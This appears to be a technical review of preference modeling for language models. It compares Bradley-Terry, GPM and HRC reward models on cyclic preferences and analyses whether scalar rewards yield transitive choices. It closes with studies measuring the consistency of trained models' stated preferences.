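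Then s(A over B) = 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. The formula gives the same value for B over C and for C over A. Since σ(0.866) ≈ 0.70, each reply beats the next about 70% of the time.

A scalar reward is a special case in which the second number is always 1. With vectors (r_i, 1) and (r_j, 1), the formula gives s = r_i − r_j, as in the Bradley-Terry model. These vectors all end on a horizontal line above the origin, so they can't go all the way around the origin to form a cycle.

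Larger versions give each response several pairs of numbers. Each pair defines a plane, and the model multiplies each plane's score by a weight it computes from the prompt, then adds the results. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that 2n numbers per response are enough to match any set of log-odds among n responses. The trained models use between two and eight numbers, so the guarantee covers only small sets of responses.

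The trained models are restricted further because they give every vector a length of one. By the law of sines, three unit vectors in one plane can produce a cycle only if its three log-odds could be the side lengths of a triangle. In the running example, the log-odds are 2.197, 0.405 and 0.405. The first is larger than the other two combined, so a model with two numbers per reply can't produce this cycle. A model with four numbers per reply can, because each vector then spans two planes and can be short in one and long in the other.

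### Accuracy on cyclic data

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tests both kinds of model on its four cyclic datasets, using Gemma 2B, a small language model, as the base. GPM predicted preferences with 100% accuracy on every dataset. The Bradley-Terry model's accuracy was 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%, which the paper compares to random guessing. But any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right, so a scalar model can't exceed 66.7%. Three of the four results are close to that limit.

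The researchers trained the models for 50 passes over the data and tested them on different comparisons from the same dataset. The criterion in these small datasets switches from pair to pair, so the results show that GPM can store cycles but not how common cycles are.

The paper also offers two examples of cycles that supposedly arise without a change of criterion. In one, a user asks about the history of the Mississippi Arts Center. The paper suggests that some people would prefer response A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because C describes a different institution, and C to A because C is more thorough. These are three different criteria, and the paper reports no labeler who made these choices. It also lists four quality ratings for each response, and their averages rank C first at 4.25, then A at 3.5 and B at 3.25.

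### Accuracy on a standard benchmark

*RewardBench* (2024) is a benchmark of 2,958 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. One easy subset pairs better responses from GPT-4-Turbo with worse ones from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Two responses can't form a cycle, so a scalar reward could get every prompt right. Any advantage for GPM must therefore be indirect. For example, cycles in the training data might distort a scalar model's scores but not GPM's predictions.

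*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that GPM raised the average score from 74.85% to 82.29% with Gemma 2B, and from 90.56% to 91.90% with Llama 3.1 8B. The GPM scores are the best among four vector sizes. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* later retrained both kinds of model, which allows a comparison at the same vector sizes.

| Base model | Trained for | Bradley-Terry | GPM, 2 numbers | GPM, 4 numbers |
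|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 74.85% | 80.33% | 80.43% |
| Gemma 2B | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 79.76% | 80.99% | 80.79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 90.56% | 91.37% | 91.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 90.46% | 91.14% | 91.08% |

With Gemma 2B and two numbers per response, GPM's lead over Bradley-Terry fell from 5.5 points to 1.2, because the Bradley-Terry score rose by 4.9 points while GPM's hardly changed. Most of the original gain on the small model therefore probably came from a poorly trained baseline.

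### Training language models with GPM

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also trained Llama 3 8B with both kinds of preference model, using SPPO and a variant called General Preference Optimization (GPO), which replaces win rates with log-odds. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, a response's average log-odds are its reward minus the opponent's average reward, so GPO maximizes reward as RLHF does. When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is still a mixture, but in different proportions. In the running example, C would get 73% of the probability instead of 67%.

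Two sizes of preference model, two training methods and three rounds of training gave 12 comparisons of GPM with Bradley-Terry on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPM led to a higher raw win rate in all 12, but to a lower length-adjusted win rate in 10. The models trained with GPM wrote longer responses. After three rounds of GPO with the larger preference model, the average length was 3,249 tokens with GPM and 1,969 with Bradley-Terry. The paper suggests that GPM may better recognize the value of comprehensive answers, but the results also fit a simple bias toward length. On MT-Bench, the same two models scored 7.54 out of 10 with GPM and 8.26 with Bradley-Terry, while Llama 3 had scored 8.03 before training.

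*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from GPM. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a GPM with three planes computes each response's average score against the other seven, separately in each plane. The method rescales these averages so that they vary equally in every plane, then adds them using the GPM's weights. If the differences between responses later become concentrated in one plane, a controller reduces that plane's weight. The trained model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for a similar reinforcement learning method with a Bradley-Terry reward. Its responses were also shorter.

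That comparison changes the preference model, the rescaling and the controller at once. The method also gives each response in a group a single total, which ranks the responses within that group. Umer and colleagues attribute the gain to using several dimensions, but a single plane can already store a cycle. In their table, models trained with GPM under SPPO and GPO reach only about 39%, so the gain seems to depend more on how the method uses the planes than on GPM's ability to represent cycles.

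### Separating rank from cyclicity

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* objects that GPM mixes rank with cyclicity. One response can beat every member of a cycle, as y₄ did in Liu and colleagues' example. In a single plane, a vector beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, but the members of a cycle are spread all the way around. A GPM with two numbers per response therefore can't represent this case, but four numbers are enough because one plane can represent the cycle and the other the dominant response.

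The paper also claims that, however many numbers a GPM uses, some cycle will make it impossible to represent a dominant response. But the proof places a copy of the same cycle in every plane before adding the dominant response. If the cycle were kept in one plane, as in the paper's own four-number construction, the model could represent a dominant response too. The objection therefore holds for two-number models, but the proof doesn't extend it to larger ones.

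The proposed alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model, adds a scalar reward to GPM:

s(i over j) = r_i − r_j + c(i over j)

where c is a GPM score. To split known preferences in this way, we can set each response's scalar to its average log-odds against all the responses, counting zero against itself, and assign the remainder to c. In the running example, the scalars are 0.6 for A, 0 for C and −0.6 for B.

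| Pair | Log-odds | Scalar part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| B over C | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| C over A | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The scalar part ranks the replies A, C, B, as Bradley-Terry training does, and the cyclic part has the same size at every step. Three vectors 120 degrees apart, with a weight of 1.16, reproduce the cyclic part exactly. HRC can therefore represent this example with three numbers per reply, while a GPM with two numbers per reply cannot.

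The two parts are less cleanly separated in a trained HRC model. The second part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one HRC model based on Gemma 2B, the average was (0.13, −0.51), about half the length of a single vector. The paper acknowledges that the "cyclic" part may therefore carry some of the ranking.

To test the design, the researchers built datasets from UltraFeedback in which one response beats three others that form a cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, as the models learned the three pairs that included the dominant response while guessing on the other three. It then rose toward 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster than a GPM with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. A GPM with two numbers failed to learn the cycle.

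### HRC's results by domain

The main test of HRC uses a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the model must pick the one correct response out of four. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," and a model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one. A scalar reward could meet all these requirements, so this benchmark doesn't directly test cycles either.

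The table compares Bradley-Terry with the one-plane version of HRC. The number of prompts gained or lost follows from the size of each domain.

| Domain | Prompts | Gemma 2B: Bradley-Terry → HRC | Change in prompts | Llama 3.1 8B: Bradley-Terry → HRC | Change in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 45.68% → 47.58% | +9 | 64.63% → 68.42% | +18 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 32.50% → 35.63% | +5 | 34.38% → 35.00% | +1 |
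| Math | 183 | 62.30% → 61.75% | −1 | 64.48% → 60.11% | −8 |
| Safety | 450 | 80.67% → 82.00% | +6 | 92.67% → 92.89% | +1 |
| Focus | 495 | 77.17% → 79.60% | +12 | 90.91% → 94.75% | +19 |
| Ties | 102 | 37.25% → 39.22% | +2 | 73.53% → 74.51% | +1 |
| Average of domains | 1,865 | 55.93% → 57.63% | | 70.10% → 70.95% | |

The largest gains, counted in prompts, are in Factuality and in Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic. On Ties, HRC beats the best baseline by only one prompt with each base model, although *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* treats this result as evidence that HRC handles complex preferences well. HRC's average is 1.23 points above the best baseline with Gemma and 0.85 points above with Llama. A single model's average has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, but the difference between models is somewhat more precise because they were tested on the same prompts.

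Other choices can matter much more. Skywork-Reward-V2, the top model in Malik and colleagues' results, was also built on Llama 3.1 8B and averaged 84.1%.

The paper's ablations remove the weight computed from the prompt, the limit on the size of the scalar reward, or the requirement that vectors have length one, but none removes the cyclic part. These changes moved the average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, and three of the 12 altered models did better than the full version. Design details that aren't specific to cycles therefore had effects about as large as HRC's lead over the baselines.

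The comparison with Bradley-Terry comes closest to testing HRC without its cyclic part. HRC beats Bradley-Terry by 1.70 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama, but by only 0.56 and 0.45 without the prompt-dependent weight. Adding a second plane also slightly lowered HRC's average with both base models, which would be unexpected if its gains came from storing more complex cycles.

### DSPPO and the weight of the cyclic part

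To train language models with HRC, the researchers modified SPPO so that the preferences change from round to round. Their method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), uses the following score in round t:

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) · scalar part + (1 − λ/√t) · cyclic part

The idea is to teach general quality first and finer, cyclic preferences later. As t grows, both weights approach one, and the researchers prove that the average policy approaches the Nash equilibrium of the full preferences. But their experiments used λ = 1 and only three rounds. Over those rounds, the weight on the cyclic part rose from 0 to 0.29 to 0.42, while the weight on the scalar part fell from 2 to 1.71 to 1.58.

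They trained Llama 3.1 8B and used GPT-4o-mini to judge its responses to AlpacaEval 2.0. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 88% of 500 pairs checked. The table gives length-adjusted win rates after three rounds; the model scored 33.13% before training.

| Preference model and training method | Preference model from Gemma 2B | Preference model from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.08% | 40.56% |
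| GPM, SPPO | 40.25% | 41.14% |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00% | 40.62% |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75% | 41.90% |

With SPPO, HRC beat Bradley-Terry by 2.9 points when the preference model came from Gemma, but by only 0.06 when it came from Llama. DSPPO improved on both results by giving the cyclic part less weight. When the Gemma preference models were used to train a larger policy, Gemma 2 9B, the full method reached 52.20%, compared with 48.79% for Bradley-Terry and SPPO.

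The cyclic part has no weight in the first round of DSPPO, so that round serves as an ablation that the paper doesn't discuss. In the next table, "HRC with cycles" is the first round of SPPO and "HRC without cycles" is the first round of DSPPO.

| Preference model | Benchmark | Bradley-Terry | HRC with cycles | HRC without cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.35% | 39.72% | 40.33% |
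| Gemma 2B | Arena-Hard | 32.9% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2B | MT-Bench | 8.00 | 8.21 | 8.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 38.85% | 38.58% | 39.84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 35.2% | 34.1% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 8.25 | 7.78 | 8.11 |

Leaving out the cyclic part gave a better result in four of the six comparisons. With the Gemma preference model, HRC's scalar part alone also beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry model on all three benchmarks. Training the two parts together may have produced a better scalar reward, perhaps because the cyclic part fit labels that would otherwise have distorted the scalar part. DSPPO also doubles the scalar part in the first round, which makes the predicted preferences more extreme, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of removing the cyclic part.

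The researchers also varied λ with the Llama-based preference model. Setting λ = −1, which gives the scalar part no weight in the first round, lowered the final AlpacaEval win rate from 40.62% with fixed weights of one to 38.66%. With λ = 2, the cyclic part has negative weights in all three rounds (−1, −0.41 and −0.15), so training pushes against the cyclic preferences that HRC learned. The win rate was 40.15%, only about half a point below the result with fixed weights. The larger weight on the scalar part may have masked some of the harm, but if the cyclic part had been important to the final model, reversing it should have lowered the win rate more.

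## Does a transitive reward force the trained model to choose transitively?

A model trained to maximize a scalar reward can choose in a cycle, even though the reward itself cannot represent one. The reward can rank the responses to every prompt, and the best policy under it may still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A when asked to compare them. There are other ways a scalar reward could lead to transitive choices, but each requires something more than the reward itself.

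### What has been claimed

No one appears to have stated in print that a transitive reward forces the trained model to choose transitively, although several works come close. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* objects that scalar rewards impose a total ordering on the preferences that the reward model represents, rather than on the trained model's own preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly object that the reward model imposes transitivity on feedback that may not be transitive. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* notes that Bradley-Terry models underlie reward modeling, and that researchers usually treat a language model's intransitive choices as noise around one ranking. It does not derive the second point from the first.

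In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if preferences are complete, transitive and meet two further conditions, some utility function represents them. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls this the result that RLHF relies on to justify a scalar reward, and adds that essentially none of the conditions hold in practice. Conversely, anything that maximizes a utility function over a set of options chooses transitively among them. This does not guarantee that a trained model will choose transitively among A, B and C, even though it approximately maximizes its reward, because the reward scored them as replies to the student, and a choice between them is an answer to a different prompt.

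The economist Isaiah Andrews comes closest to rejecting the inference from a transitive reward to transitive choices. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), he says that RLHF and DPO generate reward signals but do not enforce coherence on a model's outputs. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning may have contributed to intransitive choices in Llama models. The inference is therefore best treated as a natural hypothesis that nobody in particular holds.

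### Every policy puts its responses in order

DPO seems to support the hypothesis. Its implicit reward comes from the trained model's own probabilities, and it puts the responses to each prompt in order. But the same calculation gives an order for any policy, however it was trained. It needs only two positive probabilities, and it always returns one number per response. A base model gets an order in this way, and so does a model trained on random labels. (If the base model is also the reference model, every response scores zero and they all tie.)

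Every such policy is also the best policy for some scalar reward. To see this, write s(x, y) for the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, and use it as the reward in the formula for the best policy:

π_ref(y | x) · exp( s(x, y) / β ) = π_ref(y | x) · π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = π(y | x)

These probabilities already sum to one, so the best policy for s is π itself. Every policy therefore has an implicit reward that orders its responses, so finding such an order can't show that training made a model transitive.

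Even a Nash policy has implicit rewards that rank the options transitively. In the running example, where the preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy has probability 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the implicit rewards are −0.69 for A and B and 0.69 for C. For the Nash policy calculated earlier with a penalty of weight 0.1, the implicit rewards rank the options C, A, B.

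The order in the implicit reward can also differ from the order in the model's probabilities, although both are transitive. Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to write the losing response as the winning one. An implicit reward gap of 3β in the winner's favor agrees with the label, but it multiplies the winner's relative probability by only about 20, so the trained model is still about five times as likely to write the loser. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that RLHF and DPO struggle to make models rank preferred outputs above dispreferred ones, even in the training data, and traced the problem to the reference model.

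### Three questions are three prompts

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) prints a typical elicitation prompt in full. The prompt describes two states of the world, asks which one the model would prefer, and tells it to answer with a single letter. Because the options are part of the prompt, changing one creates a new prompt. "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" are therefore three different prompts, each with two possible answers.

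The Bradley-Terry model doesn't connect the scores for different prompts. Zeng and colleagues define transitivity separately for each state, which for a language model means each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if their scores differ only by a constant for each prompt, and that constant can vary between prompts. If a prompt has only two answers, there is one gap between their scores, which can have any size and either sign.

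The table lists rewards for answers to the three questions, each asked in both orders. We assume all other answers score so low that the policy almost never gives them.

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward for "1" | Reward for "2" | Reply the reward favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 0 | A |
| B | A | 0 | 1 | A |
| B | C | 1 | 0 | B |
| C | B | 0 | 1 | B |
| C | A | 1 | 0 | C |
| A | C | 0 | 1 | C |

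This is a valid scalar reward because it gives each response to each prompt one number. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the best policy picks the favored reply σ(1) = 73% of the time. It favors A over B, B over C and C over A, and averaging over the two orders doesn't remove the cycle. The three rates sum to 2.19, and no mixture of rankings can produce a sum above 2. With β = 0.1, each rate exceeds 99.99%.

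The same construction can reproduce the running example exactly. If the reward gaps are 2.197, 0.405 and 0.405, the best policy chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. Scores can match these rates because "1" and "2" are responses to three different prompts, whereas no scores could match them when A, B and C were three responses to the student's prompt.

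The earlier proof depended on B's score canceling when the gaps were added. Here "B" has one score as an answer to "A or B?" and another as an answer to "B or C?". We can use the free constants to make the two equal, and do the same for C. The scores then become:

| Question | Scores |
|---|---|
| A or B? | A = 1, B = 0 |
| B or C? | B = 0, C = −1 |
| C or A? | C = −1, A = −2 |

A now scores 1 in the first question and −2 in the last. The difference of 3 is the sum of the gaps around the cycle, and no choice of constants can remove it. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't require A to have the same score in both questions, and only that requirement would make a cycle impossible.

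A neural network can compute such a reward because it takes the prompt as input. A policy that answers these questions functions as a pairwise preference model, and Munos and colleagues suggest using a prompted language model as the starting point for one. So although a scalar reward cannot represent a cycle among the responses to one prompt, training on it can still produce a policy that represents cycles among the options it compares.

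The counterexample assumes that the training prompts include questions like these. If they don't, the model's answers to such questions depend on how it generalizes, because the training objective averages rewards only over the training prompts. Wording matters for the same reason. Andrews warns that a model may answer differently when the same choice is described in different words, and a scalar reward can score A higher in one wording and B higher in another.

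All of this is derivation. It proves that a transitive reward can lead to cyclic choices, not that ordinary training does so.

### Shared features

Real networks use the same weights for every prompt, so their scores can't be set as independently as those in the table. Suppose the embedding a reward model scores represents "choosing A" in the same way wherever A appears. The score for choosing A would then be a fixed value u(A) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The gap in "A or B?" would be u(A) − u(B). Adding the gap in "B or C?" would again cancel u(B) and leave u(A) − u(C), the gap in "A or C?", so the reward could not favor a cycle.

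Networks may learn to represent an option the same way in every comparison, but this is a conjecture. Shared weights make it possible, but the option's embedding also depends on the rest of the prompt, so the network can represent A differently when it appears next to B than when it appears next to C.

Even with shared values, the trained model can inherit a cycle from the reference model. To keep the algebra simple, suppose each pair appears in only one order. For the best policy,

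log-odds(A over B) = reference model's log-odds(A over B) + [u(A) − u(B)] / β

The values cancel around a cycle, so the three log-odds have the same sum after training as before. Training adds a ranking to the reference model's choices without removing their cyclic part. For example, suppose the reference model chooses around the cycle 60% of the time at each step, and the values are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. With β = 1, the rates change as follows:

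| Choice | Reference model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 71% |
| B over C | 60% | 71% |
| C over A | 60% | 36% |

The trained model's choices now rank the replies A, B, C, so they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But A beats C only 64% of the time, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 71%. If order spreads through shared features, training should remove cycles in the majority choices before it removes violations of the stronger condition. The ranking in the choices should also match the reward's ranking of the same replies when the model writes them itself.

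Some findings resemble the first prediction. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices in four subject areas. The rankings predicted held-out choices with 94.4% mean accuracy. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found more violations of strong stochastic transitivity than random error around a single ranking could explain, in every combination of model and dataset it tested. Pretraining could also produce this pattern, so it isn't evidence that the ranking came from a reward.

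If a model's values depended only on the content of the options, it would also make the same choices however the options were presented. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. No model's choices were transitive in all 12 sets, and the results suggest that transitivity depends on both severity and order.

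### Consistent labels

Transitive choices could also come from the labels rather than from the scalar form of the reward. Suppose the training data include questions that ask the model to choose between two options, and labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. A well-fitted reward will favor the same answers, and so will a policy trained on it. But if the labelers instead prefer C to A, the reward and the policy will reproduce that cycle.

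The trained model's choices should be transitive on subjects where the labels are consistent and cyclic where the labels are cyclic. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model on the same choice questions, one with labels that follow a ranking and one with labels that form a cycle. Replacing the scalar reward with a pairwise preference model should make little difference on these questions, because each has only two possible answers and both kinds of model can match any rate at which the labels favor one of them. Consistency learned on some questions might also spread to new ones, but this is a conjecture. Most preference data rank replies to ordinary prompts, so their consistency could affect elicited choices only if the model also applies what it learned about writing replies to choosing between options.

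Andrews proposes to train for consistency without labels. In one version, a developer repeatedly gives the model a budget and asks it to buy goods, changing the prices each time. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1, and the model spends $10 on four apples and two pears. It could have bought two apples and four pears for $8, so its choice reveals a preference for the first bundle. If the prices are then swapped and it spends $10 on the second bundle, when the first would have cost $8, it reveals the opposite preference. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function can explain a set of such purchases exactly when they contain no contradictions of this kind, including longer ones that run through several purchases. The proposed penalty is the fraction by which the budgets must shrink for the contradictions to disappear, which is 20% in this example.

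Unlike the Bradley-Terry and DPO losses, this penalty depends on the model's answers to several prompts at once. Those losses add up comparisons within single prompts, so they have no term that a cycle across prompts would increase. Andrews proposes the penalty but reports no experiment testing it.

### More decisive choices

Training could also make choices look more transitive by making them less random. When the KL penalty is weak, the best policy nearly always gives the response with the highest reward. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) assumes that standard RLHF gives one option a probability close to one. The paper expects this even when the feedback is cyclic, because chance in training is likely to leave one option with a slightly higher reward.

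If training has the same effect on choice questions, it would turn weak leanings into near-certain choices. Suppose training multiplies all the log-odds by five. The next table shows how often the answers would form a cycle if we asked each question once.

| Underlying choices | Rates before | Rates after | Chance of seeing a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | A over B 60%, B over C 60%, A over C 69% | 88%, 88%, 98% | 22% → 3% |
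| Cycle | 60% at each step | 88% at each step | 28% → 69% |

Decisiveness removes accidental cycles but makes real ones easier to see. It doesn't change which option wins a pair or which of two win rates is larger, so choices that satisfied weak or strong stochastic transitivity before will still satisfy it afterward. If training only makes the model more decisive, it should change the number of cycles in single answers but not whether the choices meet these two conditions, provided researchers estimate the rates precisely. The result of the test for mixtures of rankings can change, because the limit is 2 and the rates around the cycle sum to 1.8 before and 2.65 after.

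The calculation is derived mathematically, but the idea that preference training sharpens all choices equally is a conjecture. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences between real tasks, confirming an earlier result for stated preferences. Greater decisiveness would explain why strength and coherence rise together, but so would a better understanding of the options, which could make a model both surer and more consistent. Comparing models of different capability can't separate these explanations from each other or from the effect of preference training.

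### A model as a judge

Whether a trained model judges other models' responses transitively depends on how the developer asks for the judgments. Ranking responses by how likely the model is to write them always gives an order. So does showing the model one response at a time, asking whether it is correct, and ranking by the log-odds of "Yes". But if the model sees two responses and picks the better one, each pair is a new prompt, so the counterexample applies and the same model's choices can form a cycle.

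The two methods that always give an order can also disagree with each other. *RankAlign* (2025) measures this discrepancy, called the generator-validator gap, by correlating a model's log-odds of generating an answer with its log-odds of approving that answer in a separate prompt. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) derives how the two quantities should be related if a rational agent wrote the responses, and uses a loss similar to DPO's to train models to match this relationship. Leaving out the method's correction for frequency when training Gemma-2-9b-it made the model less consistent and worse at generating answers, probably because common wording makes a response more likely without making it better. The gap is evidence against the idea that an order learned by generating responses automatically carries over to judging them.

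A judge trained on pairwise verdicts can learn transitivity most directly from its labels. If a developer derives the verdicts from ratings or rankings, the labels for each prompt are transitive. The judge may then learn to compare new responses transitively, but the loss doesn't require it to. If the verdicts instead come from direct human comparisons, they could contain a cycle, which the judge could learn.

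Some judges predict what a particular person would want. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that ask a language model for numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for an item, and then fit a utility function to the answers. It tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels and found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Such inconsistencies can occur without a cycle. For example, a model might judge that a traveler would pay $50 more for flight A than for B, $50 more for B than for C, but only $60 more for A than for C. These judgments would rank the flights consistently, but the first two differences add up to $100, not $60.

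## How transitive are the choices of trained models?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest language models it tested chose in cycles on fewer than 1% of triads, or sets of three options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applied a stricter test to other models and found inconsistencies too large to be random error around one ranking. The two results are compatible because the first measures how often choices form cycles, while the second tests whether random error can explain the inconsistencies.

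### Counting cycles

Researchers ask the model to answer "A" or "B" for each pair of options, present each pair in both orders, and average the results. They may also repeat each question several times. They can then count cyclic triads, or fit a utility model, which gives each option a score and predicts the choices from the scores.

A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triads, which is close to the maximum for a large set of options. Every triad without a cycle has exactly one option that beats the other two, and an option that beats w others overall beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triads. Summing this over all options gives the number of triads without a cycle. That number is smallest when wins are spread as evenly as possible, so with 500 options at most 25.2% of triads can be cyclic. A cycle rate of 5% is therefore about a fifth of the maximum.

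The count also depends on how far apart the options are. Suppose a model's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, three options have evenly spaced scores, and researchers record one answer per pair:

| Score gap between neighbors | Neighboring options | First and last option | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 2.8% |
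| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

A gap of 3 could mean that the model is decisive or that the options are very different, and the cycle count doesn't distinguish between these explanations. As shown earlier, decisiveness doesn't remove true cycles. A model with a fixed but arbitrary answer for each pair would be perfectly decisive, but about 25% of its triads would still be cyclic.

When the options vary widely, the count of cyclic triads can be low even if a model has no preference between similar options. For example, suppose 500 options fall into ten levels of 50, and a model always picks the option from the higher level but picks either option with equal probability within a level. A triad can be cyclic only if all three options come from the same level, which is true of 0.95% of triads. A quarter of those would be cyclic, so the overall rate would be 0.24%.

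### Utility Engineering

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 18 open models and five proprietary ones which of two outcomes they would prefer. In most experiments they put each prompt to the model ten times, in both orders, at a temperature of 1, so the model sampled its answers from its own probabilities instead of always giving the most probable one.

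The cycle rate fell steeply as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and dropped below 1% for the largest models. Larger models were also more decisive, and more consistent when the researchers varied how they presented a comparison. Their decisiveness could explain some of the fall in cycles. The paper doesn't say whether triads were counted as cyclic based on majority choices or on single sampled answers, which would make the count much more sensitive to noise. With 500 outcomes there are 20.7 million triads, so a rate of 1% would still mean about 207,000 cycles.

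The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian utility model, which uses Thurstone's Gaussian noise. Each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To save queries, they started with a random set of pairs and then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had few comparisons so far. They tested the fit by predicting which outcome the model would choose in new pairs, and accuracy rose with scale.

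Ranking outcomes by μ always gives a transitive order, so a good fit is evidence that the majority choices are mostly transitive. The choices can still violate strong stochastic transitivity, because each outcome has its own variance and the model may be much less certain about some outcomes than others. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The predicted probability is 92% for choosing A over B and 63% for B over C, but only 74% for A over C, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92%.

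Some answers depended only on position. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models use a fixed letter to express indifference, but a bias toward one letter, strong enough to override weak preferences, would produce the same pattern. Either way, researchers who tested only one order would mistake these answers for preferences and could find false cycles. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as choosing each option 50% of the time, and it made the utility models much better at predicting new choices.

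For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities also correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels, prompts with typos, and prompts that followed long software engineering logs. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

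Mazeika and colleagues call these results evidence of emergent value systems. They also warn against confusing a reward model's scores with the language model's own values.

### Consistent choices without incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the elicitation in 2026 with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The options were policy proposals and lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. Each of the four domains had between 136 and 168 options. The study withheld 5% of the pairs, fitted Thurstonian utilities to the model's choices among the rest, and predicted the choices it had withheld. The mean accuracy of 94.4% mentioned earlier conceals a modest difference between domains:

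| Domain | Mean accuracy on withheld pairs |
|---|---|
| Religions | 98.6% |
| Animal species | 93.7% |
| Countries | 93.4% |
| Policies | 92.1% |

Many of these choices were easy. Outside the policy domain, options combined a group with a number, such as one person or 1,000 people of a given religion. The models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998 between the number saved and the fitted utility. The policy options had no such numbers, and accuracy was lowest in that domain, though still high.

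The study reports that its transitivity checks passed, but it gives no cycle rate, and one can't be calculated from the accuracy. If the 5.6% of wrong predictions were random reversals among all the pairs in a ranking, the earlier formula for a labeler's errors would imply that 5.3% of triads were cyclic. If they were mostly reversals of neighboring options, the rate could be far lower, because swapping two neighbors produces another ranking, which has no cycles.

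The elicitation also used a temperature of 0, so a model with a 51% probability of choosing an option would give the same answer as one with a 99% probability. The study describes this setting as matching the original protocol, although *Utility Engineering* reports a temperature of 1 for most of its experiments. Answers at a temperature of 0 can show which option a model favors, but not how its choice rates compare across pairs, as strong stochastic transitivity requires.

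The main experiment tested whether a model would work harder for outcomes it preferred. Models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

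| Comparison | First version's win rate, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

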